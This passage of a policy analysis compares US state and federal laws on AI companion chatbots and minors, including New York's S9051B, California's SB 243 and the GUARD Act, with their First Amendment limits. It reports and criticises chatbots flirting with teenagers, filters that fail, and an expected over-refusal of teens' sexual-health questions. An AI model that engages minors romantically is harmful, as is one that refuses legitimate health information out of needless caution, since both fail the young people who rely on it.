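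Another item on the list bars outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate sexually explicit conduct". The word "describe" covers written role-play, which SB 243 mostly missed. The list does not mention romance, but a chatbot that plays a girlfriend or a friend implies a personal relationship. New York therefore doesn't let a chatbot claim to be a child's friend, while California lets one be friendly to a child within limits. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Hochul said at the signing that minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends".

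A company can offer these features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to establish that the user is an adult. An adult who skips the age check therefore gets the child's version. A company can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method of proving age, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information used to prove age immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep it.

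Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, and destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Families cannot sue under it, although Adam's Law lets them sue in California.

New York's law also has no "reasonable measures" standard. A feature is unsafe if it generates a barred output "at any point" in a conversation, so on a strict reading a single barred output in a long role-play breaks the law. A company could argue that the law regulates design features and that a rare mistake by a well-filtered model is not one. That argument seems reasonable for an assistant that refuses romance nearly every time, but weak for an app that sells it. The attorney general should use their power to write rules to settle the question, because no known filter would satisfy the strict reading.

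The law is more lenient about mistakes in age checks. If a company uses a permitted method that wrongly classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, it seems to be protected from liability until it learns the user's real age. The law requires methods to guard reasonably against evasion but sets no maximum error rate. Facial age estimation products differed widely in NIST's tests, so children's protection will depend heavily on which methods the state's rules allow.

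### One assistant in two states

Juno is a hypothetical general assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Its maker advertises it for homework and email. It never flirts first, but it will flirt if a user asks, and a 15-year-old asks it to.

In California, Juno is a companion chatbot despite its marketing, because it can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. Under SB 243, Juno may flirt with a 15-year-old, even if the company knows the user's age, as long as it sends no explicit pictures and does not urge the child to have sex. From July 2027, the company must either find out which users are under 18 and take reasonable steps to stop Juno from flirting with them, or stop Juno from flirting with anyone. The 15-year-old could still use Juno for homework, and a parent could turn its memory back on.

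In New York, the company must stop the flirtation from 1 January 2027 unless it has established that the user is an adult. If the user is 15, or is an adult who hasn't proved their age, Juno also can't remember last week's quarrel with a sister or praise an essay too warmly. It might also be barred from saying which of two opening paragraphs it prefers, if it presents this as a personal opinion. Parents can't change these settings.

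Juno's maker might avoid the California law by removing the chatbot's memory entirely, since a chatbot that starts afresh each time can hardly sustain a relationship. That would not work in New York, whose definition does not require a relationship. The company would probably end up offering a full version there to users who prove they are adults and a plain one to everyone else.

### The other states

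The table compares these laws with those elsewhere. Its information on the other states comes from a summary by Tobey and colleagues. The Colorado, Georgia and Connecticut laws take effect in 2027.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Sexual content barred for minors | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Those able to sustain a relationship | Explicit pictures and direct urging | Knowing that the user is a minor |
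| California, Adam's Law | Same | Obscene matter, sexual abuse material and romantic interest | Any user not shown to be an adult |
| New York, S9051B | Almost all | Explicit content, including descriptions, and personal relationships | Any user not shown to be an adult |
| Colorado | Any that simulate human conversation | Explicit content | A duty to estimate age |
| Georgia | Those that sustain relationships | Explicit content | A duty to estimate age, if the sexual risk justifies it |
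| Connecticut | Any that simulate human conversation | Any chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms | Offering the chatbot to a minor |
| Most others | Varies | Explicit content | Knowing, or having reason to know, that the user is a minor |

The "reason to know" standard is a compromise between California's two approaches. A company can't ignore a user who mentions being in eighth grade, but it doesn't have to investigate whether its users are children. Even this modest standard would require some companies to change, since OpenAI's adult accounts did not switch to the teenage version when testers said they were 13.

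Connecticut revived the idea behind AB 1064. A company there may not offer minors a chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, even if it has not harmed a particular child. Most language models can write a sex scene if their safeguards fail, so the law's reach will depend largely on whether "capable" means with those safeguards working. If it doesn't, the law may amount to the ban on minors' use that Newsom feared.

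### Whether wide definitions are justified

Business groups say that laws like New York's cover far more than companion chatbots. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the bill, argued that it would cover tutoring apps, language-learning tools and research assistants that posed none of the harms it was meant to address. The exemptions in the final version may apply to a research tool that sticks to its subject, but a tutoring app still appears to be covered unless a court counts tutoring as research assistance.

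The case for a wide definition is that children mostly seek company from general assistants, as the Australian survey suggested. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, which a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered. A company could also avoid such a law by changing its advertising.

That justifies covering general assistants, but not applying all 12 of New York's restrictions to them. The ban on claiming a personal relationship addresses the danger of a chatbot boyfriend, but a child seems to gain little when an assistant can't give an opinion on an essay. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

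### Sexual-health information

A vague ban on sexual content can also block useful information. A 16-year-old might ask a chatbot how contraception works, or whether a particular sexual act can pass on an infection. An honest answer may have to describe sex, and advice on using a condom could be said to "facilitate" it. New York's law contains no exception for health or education, so a chatbot could refuse to answer the teenager, or an adult who has not proved their age.

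Supporters can point to New York's definition of "sexually explicit conduct", which comes from a federal child pornography law written for graphic or lascivious images. A clinical answer about infection is very different from such images. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that California's bill generally covered "abhorrent content" that would probably get a human adult into legal trouble for saying it to a child. Explaining contraception to a teenager does not get a nurse into that kind of trouble.

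I​n court, supporters would probably be right about most health questions. But companies will set their filters long before a court rules, and they have little to gain from answering. Suppose a company thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that a frank answer will lead to the maximum penalty. The expected cost is:

$25,000 × 0.0001 = $2.50

That is far more than a free user's question is worth to the company, so a cautious company would refuse to answer or give a vague reply. Teenagers who can't ask their parents would lose the most.

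California's wording carries less of this risk, because material with serious scientific value isn't obscene and Adam's Law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and other unsafe situations. But it may also allow some erotica that New York would block. New York could get most of the benefit of both approaches by adding an exception for accurate health information, which its attorney general may be able to do by writing a rule.

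Ambrose (2026) would avoid content restrictions altogether. Her report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, is titled *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. It favours parental controls and a "child flag" that parents could choose to set on a device. Apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, but the flag would protect only children whose parents set it, and parents who don't know that a chatbot can flirt have little reason to do so.

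### Conflicting state rules

In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, Gluck and Fryc (2026) count 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and warn of a patchwork in which similar products face different rules. Ambrose makes the same complaint. Many of the differences are only of degree. If one state requires a reminder every three hours and another every hour, a company can satisfy both by sending one every hour. Based on the draft rules in California and Colorado, Eichen and Leong also expect largely the same age checks to satisfy both states.

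A few differences are harder to reconcile. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require extra steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. A chatbot has to use what a teenager said before to detect that they have mentioned suicide on three separate days. New York forbids it to use information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session, and its list makes no exception for safety. A company can obey each law by checking where the user is, but it can't give every teenager in the country the same product. California avoided this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limit on memory.

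Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has done little, so without these laws there would be almost no rules. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, notes that governors themselves acknowledge that the federal government could do more. Companies would also still face state lawsuits without chatbot statutes. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their general consumer protection laws, which give companies much less guidance than chatbot statutes do about what a chatbot may say to a child.

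TechNet, an industry group, objected that an earlier version of Adam's Law set different standards from SB 243 for sexual content and for reminders to minors. Legislators resolved this conflict in the final version by removing the older rules, but they left the six-month gap.

Differences between state laws will probably be hardest on small companies, which have few lawyers and may not want to maintain several versions of a chatbot. Some may block a state, as Chub AI blocked Australia. But blocking both California and New York would lose a company far more potential users, because the two states together have roughly twice Australia's population. A company that wants to keep both markets may find it simplest to check ages and bar romance with minors nationwide.

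## The GUARD Act and the constitutional limits on age checks in the United States

A bill in Congress, the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, would keep everyone under 18 off AI companions and require companion services to check their users' ages. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, by a vote of 22 to 0 according to Medill, the journalism school at Northwestern University. Neither chamber appears to have passed it since. Its ban on companions for minors may conflict with the First Amendment.

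### Two versions of the bill

The committee replaced Hawley's original text with a substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' version, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), repeats the original text. The difference between the two texts probably explains why press reports differ. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported a maximum fine of $100,000 and said all chatbot users would have to verify their age. Both statements fit the original text but not the one the committee approved.

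| | Original text and House bill | Senate substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | What the company designed it to do | How it behaves |
| Sexual offence | Offering a chatbot that poses a risk of drawing minors into sexual conduct | Offering a chatbot that does so |
| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
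| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

### What counts as a companion

Under the substitute, a chatbot is any service that accepts open-ended input and adapts its replies, which the developer has not fully written in advance. Software that can discuss only a narrow subject doesn't count. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" and also meets at least one of these conditions:

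- its replies persistently suggest affection or attachment, or its conversations involve emotional disclosures from the user;
- it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

Replika and Character.AI clearly fit this definition, but general assistants are harder to classify. Suppose a 15-year-old tells an assistant that her father is in hospital, and it replies sympathetically and asks about him the next day. She has made an emotional disclosure, and a government lawyer could argue that the follow-up simulates an emotional interaction. If that argument succeeded, the ban would cover the whole assistant, including the chemistry help she mostly uses it for, unless the company gave teenagers a less personal version.

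*The GUARD Act Isn't Targeting Dangerous AI* criticised the original definitions for covering everyday tools. The substitute partly fixes this, because adults would no longer have to prove their age to use an ordinary chatbot. But a company's assistant could still count as a companion without anyone intending it.

Hawley told the committee that the bill would not affect schools' use of educational chatbots, K-12 Dive reported. But the substitute has no exemption for education, unlike the laws in Washington and Oregon. A maths tutor might fall outside the bill as a narrow tool, but the bill might cover a tutor that plays a historical figure and encourages the same pupil all year.

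### Age checks and the ban on minors

The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. On that day, companion services would have to freeze every existing account until its owner proved they were an adult. They would also have to check new users' ages and recheck everyone periodically.

A service could accept an identity document, or an age record that a bank, app store or operating system had taken from such a document. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable method", which might include facial age estimation. A birth date that the user types in would not be enough by itself, so California's device signal might not qualify. Like most of the laws described earlier, the bill sets no maximum error rate.

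The bill would bar companies from selling or transferring age-check data. This would have kept that data out of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, but not users' conversations with its chatbots.

The ban applies to anyone the age check identifies as a minor, and a parent cannot consent to an exception. A company that used a reasonable process and mistook a 16-year-old for an adult would apparently not have violated the ban. The US attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each violation of the age-check rules or the ban, and the text does not require proof that the company knew it was breaking them. State attorneys general could get court orders but not money, and the bill gives families no right to sue.

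### The criminal offences

The bill also creates two crimes, which apply to all chatbots, including assistants. One is offering the public a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates such conduct "erotically" to them, or gives them certain sexual images. The other is offering a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to harm themselves or commit violence. Each carries a fine of up to $250,000 but no prison sentence.

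For both crimes, prosecutors would have to show that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or acted with "reckless disregard" for it. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A company that tested its filters carefully and missed a flaw should therefore not be convicted. Meta would have had a weaker defense in early 2025, because an employee had warned in writing that Meta AI easily broke its rules.

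The original text made it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Almost any language model poses some risk of this, so the change matters a great deal to developers.

The GUARD Act's sexual offence covers written role-play, which California's first law mostly did not. The word "erotically" should also allow a frank answer about contraception. Only the Act's ban on companions would cover a chatbot that courted a child without describing sex.

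The bill does not specify how to count offences. $250,000 would mean little to a large company if each chatbot counted as one offence, but if each child counted as one, the total could be enormous, as it was for Meta in New Mexico.

### Where the bill stands

The committee sent the substitute to the full Senate on 11 May (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2026). This allowed a vote but did not schedule one, and there is no sign that the Senate had voted by early December.

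Representatives Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the House version on the day of the committee vote. It went to two committees and was still with them in August, according to BillTrack50's *US HR8623* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the two chambers agree on one text first.

The GUARD Act also competes with other proposals in Congress. In June the House passed a package on children's online safety by a large majority, though PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) warned that differences with the Senate made its future unclear. In August a Senate committee approved four other proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version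 Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began studying companion chatbots before Hawley introduced his bill. On 11 September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about these chatbots. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, approve characters, make money from engagement and enforce their age limits.

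The FTC used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies often take years, and the FTC does not appear to have published findings from this one. The answers could still be useful, because they cover companies that eSafety's notices did not, and the FTC can require internal documents. Until the FTC publishes something, Congress can learn little from the inquiry about whether a ban is justified.

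### What the Supreme Court allowed in *Paxton*

Adults and minors both have a constitutional right to receive speech online, as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* explains. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

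In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and "harmful to minors". Roughly, this means material that would be obscene if judged by its appeal and value to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned for the majority that minors have no right to such material, so a state may keep it from them, and that this power includes the power to require proof of age. He concluded that the law burdened adults only incidentally.

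The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this easier test, a law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that strict scrutiny should apply because adults have a right to see the material and the law made that harder.

*Paxton* probably gives good support for age checks on a companion service built around explicit role-play, but it fits most companions poorly. Unlike a website's pages, a chatbot's replies do not exist until a user asks for them, so it is hard to say what share of its content is sexual. Even Alien Chat, where 29% of the sampled conversation segments were obscene by Chinese standards, might have fallen below Texas's threshold.

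The GUARD Act also has no such threshold. It classifies a chatbot as a companion based on affection, emotional conversation or a persona, none of which is obscene, even for minors. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld the age check because it enforced a valid restriction on minors. If minors have a right to talk to an affectionate chatbot, that reasoning does not apply, and the burden on adults no longer looks incidental.

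The sexual offence is easier to defend constitutionally than the ban, though it may still be too broad in some cases. It makes no exception for material with serious value, so it might cover a chatbot that quoted an explicit passage from a classic novel to a 17-year-old. Under the bill, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so the offence could survive without the ban.

### What *Brown* protected

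The main precedent against the ban is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. California had asked the Court to treat violent material like sexual material, which states may keep from children. The majority refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for minors and applied strict scrutiny.

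California's evidence failed that test. Its studies showed some correlation between violent games and aggression, but not that the games caused it, and the effects were small. The state also argued that games were different because players take part in them. The Court replied that stories have long been interactive, and mentioned books in which the reader chooses what happens next.

Congress would face similar problems. The GUARD Act's findings link AI companions to grooming, addiction and self-harm, but they cite no studies, and research on minors is limited. The Act also doesn't let parents choose to give their children access, whereas California's law let parents buy violent games for theirs.

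But unlike a game, a companion addresses a particular child, remembers what the child said and can profess love, and these differences could matter. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown* but not the reasoning, warned against assuming that new interactive technology is just like older media. His warning applies more strongly to companions than to the games in that case. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because he thought free speech did not include a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

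The government might also argue that a companion's output is not speech at all, a question the judge in the Garcia case left open. It could cite a California judge who refused in August 2026 to block a state law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he treated a personalised feed for minors as a "mirror" of the user's own interests. The comparison is weak, because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote, while a companion writes new sentences. A chatbot's affection consists almost entirely of words, so it is hard to regulate the relationship without regulating the speech.

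### Rulings since *Paxton*

No court appears to have ruled on an age-check law written for chatbots. The closest cases concern app stores and social media, and judges have disagreed.

In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked a Texas law that required app stores to check every user's age and get parents' consent for minors. He compared the law to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door, The Texas Tribune reported. He accepted that children faced serious dangers, including suicides after chatbot conversations, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Texas Federal Court Enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025). Texas appealed the same day, and it is unclear whether the appeals court has ruled.

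In 2026 federal judges also blocked social media laws in Virginia, Arkansas and Nebraska. The Nebraska ruling is the most useful for anyone redrafting the GUARD Act. The judge blocked the requirements for age verification and parental consent but left in place one for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026).

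States have also won some court rulings. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check and parental-consent law while the case continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a page of commentary on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis (2026) see this as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography.

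Most of these rulings are preliminary, and social media laws restrict access to other people's posts, which may deserve more protection than a chatbot's replies. Courts may test state chatbot laws first, since New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued New York in November over its law on social media feeds, not its chatbot law, according to *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026).

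### The sponsors' case

The sponsors rely heavily on what happened to particular children. Megan Garcia told a Senate hearing that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, and bereaved parents watched the committee vote. Hawley mainly objects that companies profit from such conversations.

His case for excluding minors is strongest where filtering has failed, as it did in Character.AI's version for teenagers. A federal law would also apply to every company, not only those that act voluntarily, and would protect children in the many states that have no chatbot law.

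The argument for barring minors is weaker for companions that are neither sexual nor dangerous. The Act's offences already address the worst conduct the sponsors describe, so those cases do not justify stopping a 17-year-old from talking to a friendly fictional detective. The best reason for doing so is that dependence can cause harm even without explicit content. Sewell Setzer's journal suggests that it can, but one case cannot show how often.

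### The critics' case

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ambrose's report, opposes the bill. Its paper *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that the bill restricts speech, threatens adults' privacy and leaves parents no role. The bill would not let a parent approve an AI companion for a shy 16-year-old, whom it treats the same as a 13-year-old.

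ITIF is right that one rule for all minors is crude. A parent who knows a child well may judge the risk better than Congress can. But parents can only do this if they know what the chatbot does, and Meta's parental controls, for example, might not reveal that a chatbot is flirting with a child. Parental choice seems a reasonable basis for rules on friendly companions, but not on sexual role-play, which few parents would knowingly approve.

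Adding a parental consent requirement might not help the bill survive a court challenge either, since the Nebraska judge blocked a consent requirement along with the age checks. A service would still have to find out which users were children and who their parents were.

ITIF also says that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches, but it offers no evidence that they do so safely. Its claim that the bill would keep children off chatbots "entirely" is too strong for the substitute, which would bar them only from companions. ITIF argues that the bill is unlikely to survive in court because it is not neutral about content. That is not enough by itself after *Paxton*, which upheld a Texas law that also singled out speech by its content. The better objection is that minors have a right to receive most of the speech the GUARD Act would keep from them.

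Finally, ITIF complains that the bill leaves stricter state laws in force, so companies would still face different rules in different states. This is a burden for them, but a federal law that overrode the states could replace New York's restrictions with weaker ones.

A rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, would give parents the role that ITIF wants. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced it two days before the GUARD Act vote. K-12 Dive reported that the bill would require parental consent and "family accounts" through which parents could oversee chatbot use by children under 13. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposes that approach. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to Congress prescribing how families should supervise their children.

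Congress could write a narrower bill that required age checks only where a chatbot offers sexual role-play, in text or pictures, and kept the criminal offence for companies that knowingly provide it to minors. *Paxton* would support much of that. For friendly companions, Congress could require parental dashboards like the one the Nebraska judge left in place. The bill would leave non-sexual romance to parents and the states, because Congress would need much better evidence of harm to justify a national ban on it.
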